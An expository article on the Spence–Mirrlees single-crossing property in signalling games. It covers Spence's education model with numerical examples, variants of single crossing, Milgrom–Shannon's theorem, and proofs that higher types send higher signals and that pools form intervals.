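# The Spence–Mirrlees single-crossing property and monotone structure in signalling equilibria

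## How can a costly signal reveal what the sender knows?

The Spence–Mirrlees single-crossing property is a condition on the preferences of people who differ in a trait that others cannot observe, such as ability. It holds when people with more of the trait need a smaller reward to accept a higher level of a visible, costly action, such as another year of education. A person's action can then carry information about the trait, and in many models people with more of the trait choose at least as high a level of the action as people with less. The property is named after Michael Spence, who studied education as a signal to employers, and James Mirrlees, who studied how to tax incomes when the government cannot observe skill.

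An employer cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring, and often not for some time afterwards. Applicants cannot convey what they know just by reporting it, because every applicant wants the employer to think well of them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked which observable characteristics might still be informative. He set aside indices, his term for characteristics that applicants cannot choose, such as age, and focused on signals, which they can change, usually at some cost. His main example was education, which costs time and mental effort as well as money.

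### The signalling game

In *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) describe the general game behind such examples. It has two players, a sender and a receiver, and three steps.

1. Chance assigns the sender a type θ, such as high or low ability. The sender learns θ. The receiver knows only how common each type is.
2. The sender chooses a signal s, such as a number of years of education.
3. The receiver observes s, revises the belief about θ, and chooses a response a, such as a wage.

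The sender's payoff u(θ, s, a) and the receiver's payoff v(θ, s, a) may depend on the sender's type θ, the signal s and the receiver's action a. This model applies to the owner of a good car who offers a warranty, or a low-risk customer who accepts a large deductible (the part of a loss that the insurer does not cover).

A labour market has many employers, but the model has to represent them as one receiver. Kreps and Sobel let two identical buyers bid against each other, which drives the price up to what both expect the purchase to be worth. Alternatively, they give a single receiver a payoff equal to minus the squared gap between the offer and the true value. The receiver then offers the expected value, because the mean minimises the average squared error. Either way, a worker's wage equals the productivity that employers expect after seeing the signal.

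An equilibrium of this game has to specify beliefs as well as actions. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of an MIT course on game theory, defines a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* by three requirements. Each type's signal must be the best one for that type, given how the receiver would respond to every possible signal. After any signal that some type does send, the receiver must update by Bayes' rule and respond optimally. If type θ has prior probability p(θ) and sends s with probability σ(s | θ), the updated belief is

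μ(θ | s) = σ(s | θ) p(θ) / Σ σ(s | θ′) p(θ′),

where the sum runs over all types θ′. After a signal that no type sends, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. There the third requirement applies: the response must be optimal for some belief, but the definition leaves open which one.

Spence, writing before the formal game-theoretic treatments of the 1980s, described equilibrium as a feedback loop. Employers set wages according to their beliefs about how education relates to productivity. Applicants choose their education in view of those wages, and employers then find out how productive their recruits are. In equilibrium, what employers find never contradicts their initial beliefs. But experience cannot contradict a belief about a level of education that nobody has, so Spence's definition, like the modern one, leaves such beliefs unrestricted.

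Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver can infer the type exactly. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. In a partly pooling equilibrium, the receiver learns something but cannot always infer the exact type, because some types share a signal while others do not, or because one type randomises between its own signal and one that another type also sends. A *pool* is any set of types that send the same signal. Every equilibrium must satisfy *incentive constraints*: no type gains by sending a signal meant for another type.

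### Two types of worker

In Spence's numerical example, the low type produces 1 and the high type produces 2. Education of y units costs the low type y and the high type y/2. It adds nothing to anyone's productivity, so employers can reward it only for what they infer from it.

Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* units of education is a high type and that anyone with less is a low type. They then pay 2 to workers who reach y* and 1 to everyone else. Faced with these wages, no worker chooses anything except 0 or y*. A little education short of y* costs something and earns nothing, and so does any education beyond y*. The employers' beliefs turn out to be correct if the low type chooses 0 and the high type chooses y*, which gives two incentive constraints:

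- for the low type, 1 ≥ 2 − y*, so y* ≥ 1;
- for the high type, 2 − y*/2 ≥ 1, so y* ≤ 2.

Separation therefore requires y* to be between 1 and 2. Spence uses strict inequalities, which exclude the endpoints, where one type is indifferent.

If y* = 1.5, a low type who imitated the high type would earn 2 and spend 1.5, keeping 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would keep without education. A high type spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25. Education raises the wage by 1 for both types, which covers the high type's cost but not the low type's.

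Wolitzky uses any finite list of productivities θ₁ < θ₂ < … and a cost of s/θ, which reproduces Spence's costs when the productivities are 1 and 2. The second-lowest type then needs education of at least (θ₂ − θ₁)θ₁ to deter the lowest type from imitating it. For Spence's numbers, this bound is again 1. The bound grows with the gap in productivity because a successful imitator would get a larger raise.

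Separation can leave both types of worker worse off than if there were no signal. If half the workers are low types and employers have no signal, they pay everyone the average, 1.5. In Spence's separating equilibria, the low type gets 1, and the high type gets less than 1.5 after subtracting the cost of more than one unit of education. High types can gain from separation when they are scarce. With three low types for every high type, the average is 1.25, while a high type who separates at y* = 1.2 keeps 1.4.

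### When education costs everyone the same

Now suppose y units of education cost both types y. The low type's constraint is still y* ≥ 1, but the high type's becomes 2 − y* ≥ 1, so y* ≤ 1. The range shrinks to the single point y* = 1, where both types are indifferent because each keeps 1 with or without education.

A separating equilibrium still exists in theory, but it requires every high type to choose education and every low type to forgo it, even though both types are indifferent between the two. If even a few low types chose education, the average productivity of educated workers would fall below 2, their wage would fall with it, and one unit of education would no longer be worth its cost to anyone. Spence's strict inequalities leave no possible y*, and he concludes that education could never convey information in such a market. Rasmusen (2005) reaches the same conclusion in the textbook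 chapter *Signalling*, arguing that low-ability workers would imitate high-ability ones if their costs were equal.

Workers may still buy education when it costs them all the same. Spence constructs an equilibrium in which they all acquire the same positive amount, y*. Let q be the share of low types. Employers pay the average productivity, 2 − q, to anyone with at least y* and pay 1 to anyone with less. All workers then choose y* as long as it does not exceed 1 − q. With q = 1/2, everyone may spend as much as 0.5 on education, and employers learn nothing from it about who is more productive.

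Spence also considers more general costs, a₁y for the low type and a₂y for the high type. The two incentive constraints then give

1/a₁ ≤ y* ≤ 1/a₂.

The range is wide when a₂ is far below a₁ and shrinks to a point when the two are equal. If education costs the high type more, no y* satisfies both constraints. The range depends on the cost of *additional* education. Suppose education level y costs both types y, but high types receive a grant of 0.3 whether they study or not. The grant makes them better off, but it adds 0.3 to both sides of their constraint and cancels out, so the range is again the single point 1.

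A difference in the cost of additional education may not be enough to separate the types, because a suitable amount of education must also be available. In an example of Spence's, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Three units cost the high type 1.5, more than the raise of 1 that they could bring, and one unit costs the low type no more than the raise, so it does not reliably keep low types out. Rasmusen has a similar case with a single course that costs a worker of productivity θ 8/θ. When the productivities are 2 and 5.5, the course separates the types, because it would cost a low type 4 for a raise of 3.5. If the higher productivity is 12 instead, the raise is 10, so low types take the course too, and high types cannot set themselves apart with a longer course because none is available.

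### Other equilibria in the same market

If the costs are again y and y/2 and half the workers are low types, this market has equilibria in which employers learn little or nothing, as well as the separating equilibria.

In the simplest pooling equilibrium, employers ignore education and pay everyone 1.5, so nobody acquires any, and employers never see anything that would change their beliefs. In another, everyone acquires, say, 0.4 units, because employers assume anyone with less is a low type and would pay that person only 1.

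In one partially pooling equilibrium, all high types and one in three low types choose 0.75 units of education, while the other low types choose 0. Three in four educated workers are then high types, so the educated wage is 1.75 by Bayes' rule. A low type keeps 1 with or without education, and so is willing to randomise. A high type keeps 1.375 with education and only 1 without it. If employers assume that a worker with any other level of education is a low type, no worker wants to deviate.

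| Equilibrium | Low type's education | High type's education | Wages paid | Low type keeps | High type keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating at 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Partly pooling | 0 or 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 and 1.75 | 1 | 1.375 |
| Pooling at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Pooling at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The low type never acquires more education than the high type in these cases. But the amounts of education and the payoffs vary considerably, and much of the variation comes from beliefs about signals that nobody sends. The pool at 0.4, for example, depends on what employers would think of a worker with less education, even though no such worker applies. Game theorists have proposed restrictions on these beliefs to rule out the less plausible equilibria.

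### The condition's two origins

Spence stated his critical assumption as a negative correlation between signalling costs and productivity. Two years earlier, in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) had made a related assumption while studying how a government should tax incomes when it can see what people earn but not how skilled they are. William Vickrey had formulated the problem mathematically in 1945 but could not solve it, according to Näslund's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1996 Nobel prize in economics, which Mirrlees and Vickrey shared.

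In Mirrlees's model everyone has the same tastes for consumption and leisure, but a person of skill n who works for time t supplies nt units of labour. He assumed that, at a given level of consumption, the more people already work, the more extra consumption they need in return for working one per cent longer. A skilled person supplies any given quantity of labour in less time than an unskilled one, and so needs less extra consumption to supply one per cent more. Mirrlees's first theorem follows from this and states that, whatever the tax schedule, the quantity of labour people supply never falls as skill rises. Labour corresponds to education in Spence's model, and consumption after tax corresponds to the wage.

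One diagram can show both assumptions, with the signal on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis. An indifference curve for each type joins the combinations of signal and reward that the type finds equally good. Under either assumption, the high type's curve is flatter than the low type's wherever they meet, so the two can cross only once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a survey of the work for which Spence shared that year's Nobel prize, treats Spence's assumption as closely related to Mirrlees's and gives "Mirrlees-Spence condition" as a common name for conditions of this kind.

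Signalling and *screening* differ in who moves first. In signalling, the informed side acts and the receiver then interprets the action. In screening, the uninformed side offers a menu, such as a tax schedule or a set of insurance policies, and each informed person picks from it. Incentive constraints apply in both, but a menu fixes the response to every choice in advance, so the outcome does not depend on what the uninformed side would believe after an unexpected choice.

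## What exactly does single crossing say, and which versions must be kept apart?

Economists use "single crossing" for several conditions that are not equivalent. Some concern indifference curves over signals and responses, while others concern only how much each type gains from a higher signal once the response to every signal is fixed. The difference matters in signalling because wages depend on employers' beliefs, and a condition that holds under one wage schedule can fail under another.

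### The slopes of indifference curves

In the diagram of indifference curves, with the signal s on the horizontal axis and the response a on the vertical axis, the curves slope upwards, because the sender's payoff u(θ, s, a) falls with the signal and rises with the response. The slope of type θ's curve is

da/ds = −(∂u/∂s) / (∂u/∂a),

which is the marginal cost of the signal divided by the marginal value of the response. It measures the raise that this type needs in return for a little more of the signal. The Spence–Mirrlees condition holds when, at every point in the plane, higher types have a lower slope.

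In Spence's example, y units of education cost a low type y and a high type y/2, so their indifference curves have slopes 1 and 1/2. Starting from no education and a wage of 1, a low type would need a wage of 2 to accept one unit of education, and a high type only 1.5. If an employer offers 1.8 for one unit, the high type accepts and the low type declines. Any offer that splits the two types in this way lies between their indifference curves through the starting point.

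The ranking of slopes explains why the two types' curves cannot cross twice. Wherever they meet, the high type's curve is flatter, so from left to right it passes from above the low type's curve to below it. To cross again, it would have to pass back above, which would require it to be the steeper curve at that point.

The direction of the ranking also matters. If higher types had the *steeper* curves everywhere, two curves would still cross at most once, but higher types would need larger raises and would tend to choose less education.

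With a separable payoff, u = V(a) − c(s, θ), the slope is (∂c/∂s)/V′(a). The denominator is the same for every type, so the slope falls with type exactly when the marginal cost of the signal does. For a smooth cost function it is enough that

∂²c/∂s∂θ < 0

everywhere. Wolitzky's cost, s/θ, passes this test, because the derivative is −1/θ². If the value of the response also varies with type, a low marginal cost no longer guarantees a flat curve. A high type who finds education cheap but cares little about wages may still need a large raise.

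Kreps and Sobel state the condition without derivatives, for pairs of a signal and a response. If some type likes a higher signal paired with one response at least as much as a lower signal paired with another, then every higher type must strictly prefer the pair with the higher signal. They require this only for responses that would be optimal for the receiver under some belief about the sender.

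They also allow the receiver to randomise. The sender then compares lotteries, and indifference curves drawn for non-random responses may not settle the comparison. Kreps and Sobel give two common cases in which the curves are sufficient. In one, the sender's payoff is a wage minus a cost, so only the average wage matters to the sender. In the other, the receiver has a single best response to each belief and therefore never randomises.

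### Conditions on the gain from a higher signal

Now fix the response to every signal, for example by supposing that workers know the wage schedule a(s). A worker's payoff then depends only on signal and type, and one can write it as f(s, θ) = u(θ, s, a(s)). For two signals s₁ < s₂, let

Δ(θ) = f(s₂, θ) − f(s₁, θ)

be type θ's gain from choosing the higher one. The conditions below restrict how this gain varies with type, and each must hold for every pair of signals.

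*Increasing differences* means that Δ(θ) never falls as θ rises. In the strict form, Δ(θ) always rises with θ. If f is smooth, increasing differences is equivalent to ∂²f/∂s∂θ ≥ 0.

The *single-crossing property* comes from Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, a general study of when the best choice in a decision problem rises with some parameter of the problem. It restricts only the sign of the gain. For any types θ₁ < θ₂,

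- if Δ(θ₁) ≥ 0, then Δ(θ₂) ≥ 0;
- if Δ(θ₁) > 0, then Δ(θ₂) > 0.

As the type rises, the gain can therefore go from negative to positive but never back, although it may be zero for a range of types in between. The *strict* single-crossing property rules out such a range by requiring that Δ(θ₂) > 0 whenever Δ(θ₁) ≥ 0, so at most one type can be indifferent between any two signals. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey, 2001) also defines a *weak* form, under which Δ(θ₁) > 0 implies only Δ(θ₂) ≥ 0.

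The following gains, for three rising types, tell these conditions apart.

| Gains from the higher signal | Increasing differences | Strict single crossing | Single crossing | Weak single crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| −1, 0, 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| −1, 2, 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| −1, 1, 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| −1, 1, −1 | no | no | no | no |

Increasing differences implies single crossing, because a gain that never falls cannot turn positive and then return to zero or below. Likewise, strictly increasing differences implies strict single crossing. The table shows that neither converse holds, and that increasing differences alone does not imply strict single crossing.

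*Log-supermodularity* replaces differences with ratios. It applies to positive payoffs and holds when f(s₂, θ)/f(s₁, θ) never falls as the type rises, or equivalently when the logarithm of f has increasing differences. It also implies single crossing, because the gain is positive exactly when the ratio exceeds 1. Log-supermodularity is convenient for payoffs that are products. For example, if a bidder values an object at θ, bids b < θ, wins with probability P(b) and pays the bid only after winning, the expected payoff is (θ − b)P(b). Its logarithm is ln(θ − b) + ln P(b), which has cross derivative 1/(θ − b)². This is positive regardless of P.

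Increasing differences and log-supermodularity do not imply each other. Suppose the higher signal raises a low type's payoff from 1 to 2 and a high type's from 10 to 12. The gain rises with type, from 1 to 2, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2. If the two types swap payoffs, the ratio rises and the gain falls.

The mathematics of sign changes is older than its use in signalling. Samuel Karlin treated it at length in *Total Positivity* (1968), where log-supermodularity is called total positivity of order two. Economists later used this theory to determine when a single sign change remains after averaging over an unknown state of the world.

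### From curves to gains

The Spence–Mirrlees condition implies strict single crossing for every wage schedule. Take any schedule a(s), and suppose that type θ₁ weakly prefers the higher signal s₂ to s₁, given the wage for each. The point (s₂, a(s₂)) then lies on or above θ₁'s indifference curve through (s₁, a(s₁)). A higher type's curve through (s₁, a(s₁)) is flatter, so it lies strictly below θ₁'s curve at s₂. The point (s₂, a(s₂)) is therefore strictly above the higher type's curve, which means that the higher type strictly prefers s₂. The argument assumes that both curves extend from s₁ to s₂, which they might not do if wages had an upper limit.

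The converse holds only approximately, because strict single crossing does not require a strict ranking of slopes at every point. Suppose the payoff is the wage minus the cost of the signal, and the marginal cost is 1 + (s − 1)²/θ. At s = 1 all types have the same marginal cost, so their curves have the same slope. But any increase in the signal passes through other values of s, where higher types have lower marginal costs, so the total cost of the increase is strictly lower for them and strict single crossing still holds. *Strict Single Crossing and the Strict Spence-Mirrlees Condition* (Edlin and Shannon, 1998), a comment on Milgrom and Shannon's article, addresses the relation between the two strict conditions.

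### Ordinal and cardinal conditions

Single crossing depends only on how each type ranks the alternatives, so it is an *ordinal* condition. Increasing differences also depends on the size of the gains, which makes it *cardinal*.

Suppose three workers of rising ability would gain −1, 2 and 1 from a course. The gain changes sign once, so single crossing holds and the two more able workers take the course, although the most able worker gains less than the middle one. If everyone must also pay a fee of 1.5, the gains become −2.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These change sign twice, so single crossing fails and only the middle worker takes the course.

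If the gains have increasing differences, they rise with ability, and a fee that is the same for all types keeps them rising because it lowers every gain by the same amount. With gains of −1, 1 and 2, for example, a fee of 1.5 leaves −2.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so only the most able worker takes the course.

Single crossing still holds after every uniform cost is subtracted if and only if the function has increasing differences. If a lower type gained more from the course than a higher type, then at any fee between their gains the lower type would take the course and the higher type would refuse. Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, study the general problem that the sum of two functions with the property may lack it.

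One advantage of ordinal conditions is that they do not depend on the scale of utility. Suppose the higher signal raises a low type's payoff from 1 to 9 and a high type's from 25 to 36. The gains are 8 and 11, so the high type gains more, as increasing differences requires. If we take the square root of every payoff, the low type goes from 1 to 3 and the high type from 5 to 6, so the gains are now 2 and 1. Each type still ranks the signals as before, so single crossing is unaffected, but increasing differences no longer holds.

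Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, note a practical drawback of the ordinal approach. Economic models often add terms, such as a profit and a tax, and researchers then fall back on cardinal conditions because addition preserves them.

In signalling, the wage is one of the added terms. If the payoff is the wage minus the cost of the signal, raising the wage for one signal adds the same amount to every type's payoff from that signal. An employer who paid graduates of the course 1.5 less would have the same effect as the fee. So single crossing can hold under one wage schedule and fail under another, and different equilibria of the same game have different schedules. Conditions on signal–response pairs, such as Spence–Mirrlees, avoid this problem because they cover all the schedules at once.

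In a version of the used-car example from Kreps and Sobel's survey, the ordinal and cardinal conditions coincide. A seller proposes a warranty of length m and a price d, and receives U(θ, m) + d if the buyer accepts. Single crossing here means that if one type weakly prefers a longer warranty at one price to a shorter warranty at another, every higher type strictly prefers the longer warranty at those same prices.

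Since the model places no limit on prices, one can choose two prices that leave type θ₁ exactly indifferent between warranties m₁ < m₂. A higher type θ₂ strictly prefers the longer warranty at those prices only if

U(θ₂, m₂) − U(θ₂, m₁) > U(θ₁, m₂) − U(θ₁, m₁).

This is strictly increasing differences in U, so an ordinal condition on all pairs of warranty and price is equivalent to a cardinal condition on warranties alone.

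### Milgrom and Shannon's theorem

Single crossing is central because it is exactly the condition under which best choices rise with type, whatever the menu. A type may have several best choices, so stating this precisely requires comparing sets of choices.

The usual comparison is the *strong set order*. A set H is at least as high as a set L if, for every h in H and every l in L, the larger of the two numbers is in H and the smaller is in L. For example, {2, 3} is higher than {1, 2}. But {1, 3} is not higher than {2}, because the larger of 1 and 2 is 2, which is not in {1, 3}. Every set is at least as high as itself.

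Milgrom and Shannon proved that, when the signal is a single number, the payoff f has the single-crossing property if and only if, for every menu of signals from which the types have best choices, the set of best choices never falls in the strong set order as the type rises.

To prove that single crossing is sufficient, let θ₁ < θ₂, let x be a best choice for θ₁, and let y be a best choice for θ₂ from the same menu. If x ≤ y, the larger choice is already best for θ₂ and the smaller for θ₁, so there is nothing to show. Suppose instead that x > y.

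1. Type θ₁ could have chosen y, so its gain from moving up from y to x is at least zero. By single crossing, θ₂'s gain from the same move is at least zero too. Since y is already a best choice for θ₂, x must also be one.
2. If θ₁ strictly preferred x to y, θ₂ would strictly prefer it as well, and y would not be a best choice for θ₂. Type θ₁ must therefore be indifferent, so y is a best choice for θ₁ too.

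The larger signal, x, is therefore in θ₂'s set, and the smaller signal, y, is in θ₁'s set, as the strong set order requires. Step 1 uses the weak-inequality half of the definition, and step 2 uses the strict-inequality half.

Menus of two signals are enough to show necessity. If the lower type weakly prefers the higher signal and the higher type strictly prefers the lower one, the higher type's only best choice is the lower signal, and the order fails. The order also fails if the lower type strictly prefers the higher signal and the higher type is indifferent, because the lower signal is then a best choice for the higher type but not for the lower type.

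Because single crossing concerns choices from every menu, its failure shows only that choices would fall with type from some menu, which may not be the one senders face. For example, suppose that moving from s₁ to s₂ raises a low type's payoff by 1 and lowers a high type's by 1, which violates single crossing. If the menu also contains a signal above s₂ that both types much prefer, they both choose it, and the violation has no effect.

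The theorem also assumes that signals are ordered. *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2022) drops this assumption and examines only the conditions under which the types that choose an option form an interval.

Milgrom and Shannon's full result covers choices with several components, such as years of education and hours of practice. Single crossing is not enough for these choices, because a higher type who raises one component might want to lower another, so they add a condition called *quasi-supermodularity*. For two components, it means that if raising one is beneficial when the other is low, it is still beneficial when the other is high.

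Amir and Rietzke relax this requirement for comparisons between two decision makers, such as a monopolist and a welfare-maximising planner. They require only that some quasi-supermodular payoff lie between the two decision makers' payoffs, meaning that any increase in the choices that raises the lower payoff also raises the middle one, and any that raises the middle one also raises the higher. The middle payoff may be one of the original two. In their example it is the planner's, and they show that under suitable conditions on demand the monopolist produces less of every good than the planner.

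### Ties and strictly rising choices

As Athey points out, the theorem allows some decreasing patterns of choice. If signals 2 and 3 are both best for two types, the lower type may choose 3 and the higher type 2. Each type has a best choice that fits an increasing pattern, but need not choose it.

Under strict single crossing, a higher type never chooses a smaller action than a lower type. Suppose a lower type chose x and a higher type chose a smaller y. The lower type would weakly prefer x to y, so the higher type would strictly prefer x, and y could not be a best choice. *Weak and Strong Monotone Comparative Statics* (Shannon, 1995) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this conclusion and for the weaker one that some increasing selection exists.

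Even the strict property allows different types to make the same choice. Suppose type θ receives θs from signal s, which costs 1 per unit up to s = 1 and 3 per unit beyond it. Every type between 1 and 3 chooses s = 1, because the benefit per unit, θ, exceeds the cost per unit below that point and falls short of it above. Yet the gain from moving to any higher signal rises strictly with type.

Edlin and Shannon's *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics* (1998) gives conditions under which choices do rise strictly with type. It combines a stronger, differential version of single crossing with first-order conditions. In the simplest case, the marginal payoff ∂f/∂s rises strictly with type. Suppose a type's best signal s* lies inside the available range and f is smooth there. The marginal payoff at s* is then zero for that type and positive for any higher type. A higher type can therefore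 do better with a signal slightly above s*, and since it never chooses one below s*, its choice must be strictly higher. The paper applies these results to problems including optimal taxes and firms' output decisions.

This reasoning fails at the kink in the example above, because the marginal payoff jumps from positive to negative at s = 1 and is never zero for the types that choose s = 1. Wage schedules in signalling games can also jump. In the pooling equilibrium of Spence's market at 0.4 units of education, the wage rises from 1 to 1.5 at that level, and both types choose it although their marginal costs differ by a factor of two.

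## Why must higher types send higher signals, and why are pools intervals?

An equilibrium fixes the receiver's response to every signal, so all types choose from the same menu of signals and responses. Under the Spence–Mirrlees condition, a higher type choosing from this menu never sends a lower signal than a lower type does. Kreps and Sobel state this as a proposition about every Nash equilibrium of a signalling game with the single-crossing property. They give no proof, but a direct one takes only a few lines and shows where each assumption is used.

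### The proposition and its proof

Suppose the single-crossing condition holds for pairs of a signal and a response. The proposition is that if, in some equilibrium, type θ₁ sends signal s₁ with positive probability and a higher type θ₂ sends signal s₂ with positive probability, then s₂ ≥ s₁. This also covers types that randomise, because each signal need only be sent with positive probability.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the receiver's responses to the two signals, and suppose that, contrary to the proposition, s₁ > s₂.

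1. Type θ₁ sends s₁ although it could have sent s₂, so u(θ₁, s₁, a₁) ≥ u(θ₁, s₂, a₂).
2. The first of these pairs contains the higher signal. By single crossing, the higher type strictly prefers it: u(θ₂, s₁, a₁) > u(θ₂, s₂, a₂).
3. Type θ₂ would therefore gain by switching from s₂ to s₁, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

For example, suppose that s years of education cost a worker of productivity θ an amount s/θ, and that a worker of productivity 1 studies for three years while a worker of productivity 2 studies for only two. The less productive worker accepts the third year only if it raises the wage by at least 1. That year would cost the more productive worker 0.5, so this worker would gain at least 0.5 by studying for a third year too.

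Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, start the argument with the high type, θ₂. If θ₂ sends the lower signal, it weakly prefers that signal to the higher one. Every lower type must then strictly prefer the lower signal, because if one weakly preferred the higher signal, single crossing would imply that θ₂ strictly preferred it.

The proof uses only signals that some type sends in equilibrium, so it does not depend on the receiver's beliefs after unexpected signals. The proposition therefore holds even in equilibria that rely on implausible beliefs after such signals. Cho and Sobel point out that it also does not require all types to prefer higher responses.

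### Adding the two incentive constraints

When the payoff is separable, there is another short proof. Write the payoff as V(a) − c(s, θ). The two types' incentive constraints are

V(a₁) − c(s₁, θ₁) ≥ V(a₂) − c(s₂, θ₁),

V(a₂) − c(s₂, θ₂) ≥ V(a₁) − c(s₁, θ₂).

If we add them, V(a₁) and V(a₂) appear on both sides and cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

c(s₁, θ₁) − c(s₂, θ₁) ≤ c(s₁, θ₂) − c(s₂, θ₂).

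If s₁ were greater than s₂, this would mean that the extra signal costs the low type no more than it costs the high type. But the condition requires it to cost the low type strictly more, so s₁ cannot exceed s₂. With the cost s/θ, the inequality becomes

(s₁ − s₂)(1/θ₁ − 1/θ₂) ≤ 0.

The second factor is positive, so the first cannot be.

The proof works however employers set wages, because the wages cancel. It also works if employers randomise, since the expected values of V cancel in the same way. They would not cancel if the value of the response depended on the sender's type. *Monotone equilibria in signaling games* (Liu and Pei, 2020) shows that in that case a higher type may send a lower signal even though higher signals cost it less.

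The same addition applies to Kreps and Sobel's used-car game, in which the seller proposes both a warranty and a price. These two-part signals have no natural order. But if a buyer is equally likely to accept two sellers' offers, the prices cancel, and the seller of the better car must offer a warranty at least as long as the other's.

### Why pools have no gaps

Suppose that, of three types θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃, the lowest and the highest both send signal s. Let s′ be any signal that the middle type sends with positive probability. Comparing θ₂ with θ₁ gives s′ ≥ s, and comparing it with θ₃ gives s′ ≤ s, so s′ = s and the middle type sends s with certainty. A pool thus contains every type between its lowest and highest members.

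Kreps and Sobel note that the types at the ends of a pool have more freedom than those between them. The highest may sometimes send a higher signal, and the lowest may sometimes send a lower one. In the partly pooling equilibrium of Spence's market, for instance, the low type is at the bottom of the pool and sometimes gets no education.

At most one type can send both of two different signals. If two types both sent s and s′, the lower type would sometimes send the higher signal while the higher type sometimes sent the lower, which the proposition excludes. The pools therefore follow one another in rising order and overlap at most at their ends. This implies, without the model having to assume it, that the average productivity of the senders, and so the wage, never falls as education rises from one level in use to the next.

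To see why the least and the most productive workers cannot share a signal that the others do not send, consider a market with workers of productivity 1, 2 and 3, and three workers of productivity 1 for every worker of productivity 3. Suppose workers of productivity 1 and 3 get no education and earn their average productivity, 1.5, while workers of productivity 2 get s units and earn 2. If s units of education cost s/θ for a worker of productivity θ, workers of productivity 2 will accept at most one unit for the raise of 0.5. Workers of productivity 3 would accept up to 1.5 units for the same raise, so they would leave the pool.

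### What the proof assumes

The proof has four premises.

- The types lie on one line. If applicants differ in both ability and patience, for example, it may be impossible to rank two of them or to say who lies between them.
- Every type faces the same menu of signals and responses. The proof supposes that each type could send the other's signal and would get the same response to it. If workers of productivity 2 live too far from a college, workers of productivity 1 and 3 may share a degree that those between them lack. If employers also see test scores, the same degree leads to different expected wages for different types. Kartik and colleagues make a similar point about senders whose type is correlated with the receiver's private information. Such senders expect different responses to the same signal, so they are in effect choosing from different menus.
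- The condition holds for pairs of a signal and a response, including random responses if the receiver may randomise.
- The higher type's preference in step 2 is strict.

The proof also relies on every type choosing optimally. With a continuum of types, maximizing the sender's average payoff does not guarantee this, because each type has probability zero and its mistakes do not affect the average. When Liu and Pei extend a related theorem to infinitely many types, they therefore define equilibrium by requiring the sender to choose optimally once it knows its type.

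### Why the preference must be strict

Suppose two courses cost every worker the same amount, and there are as many workers of productivity 1 as of productivity 3. If workers of productivity 1 and 3 take one course and workers of productivity 2 take the other, average productivity is 2 in both groups, so both courses lead to a wage of 2. Nobody gains by switching, yet the first pool is not an interval because it includes productivities 1 and 3 but not 2.

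The same thing can happen when one signal costs more than the other. Suppose s units of education now cost every worker s in the earlier market, which has three workers of productivity 1 for every worker of productivity 3. In one equilibrium, workers of productivity 1 and 3 get no education and earn 1.5. Workers of productivity 2 get half a unit and earn 2, which leaves them 1.5 after the cost of education. Employers pay 1 to anyone with a different amount of education. The most productive workers then get less education than those in the middle.

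This market satisfies a weaker form of the condition, in which a higher type likes the higher signal at least as much as a lower type does but need not strictly prefer it. Step 2 then shows only that θ₂ weakly prefers s₁, which does not contradict its choice of s₂.

Even so, Milgrom and Shannon's theorem implies that the order can break down only when both types are indifferent between the two signals.

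A small difference in costs is enough to rule out the gap. Suppose that half a unit of education costs 0.50 for workers of productivity 1, 0.49 for workers of productivity 2 and 0.48 for workers of productivity 3. Workers of productivity 2 will accept it only for a raise of at least 0.49, and workers of productivity 3 will forgo it only if the raise is at most 0.48, so no raise meets both conditions.

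### Contiguous and monotone strategies

A strategy is *contiguous* if the types that send any given signal form an interval. It is *monotone* if a higher type never sends a lower signal than a lower type. Every monotone strategy is contiguous, because if two types send the same signal, any type between them must send it too.

Interval pools do not imply that higher types send higher signals. Suppose that types 1 and 2 study for two years, type 3 for one year and type 4 for three. Each group is an interval, but type 3 studies for less time than type 2. Pools can also be intervals when signals fall with type. This happens if higher types need larger raises for the same increase in the signal, since the proposition then applies with the order of the types reversed.

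Unlike monotonicity, contiguity makes sense when the signals have no order, as with a choice between degrees in law, music and chemistry. Kartik and colleagues study preferences over such options. For two options x and y, let

D(θ) = u(x, θ) − u(y, θ)

be type θ's gain from having x instead of y. In a signalling game, an option consists of a signal and the response to it.

A payoff has *single-crossing differences* if, for every pair of options, the sign of D changes in only one direction as the type rises. The sign may go from negative through zero to positive or the reverse, and the direction may differ from pair to pair. In the strict form, at most one type is indifferent between any given pair of options.

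Kartik and colleagues state in the first part of their Theorem 1 that single-crossing differences imply *interval choice*, which means that, for any menu, the types for which a given option is optimal form an interval.

To see why, suppose x is optimal for both a low type and a high type, and compare it with any other option y on the menu. D is at least zero for both types. Since its sign changes in only one direction, D cannot be negative for a type between them. This holds for every y, so x is optimal for all types in between.

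As a partial converse, any *strict violation* of single-crossing differences, as Kartik and colleagues call it, rules out interval choice. For example, suppose that the least able and the most able applicants strictly prefer music to law, given the wage that each brings, while an applicant of middling ability strictly prefers law. If these are the only two options, the applicants who choose music do not form an interval.

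Violations of single-crossing differences that involve indifference may be harmless. Suppose there are three types, and the outer two strictly prefer x to y while the middle one is indifferent. The sign of D goes from positive to zero and back to positive, so single-crossing differences fail. But x is optimal for all three types and y only for the middle one, and both sets are intervals. The set of types that choose x has a gap only if the middle type chooses y.

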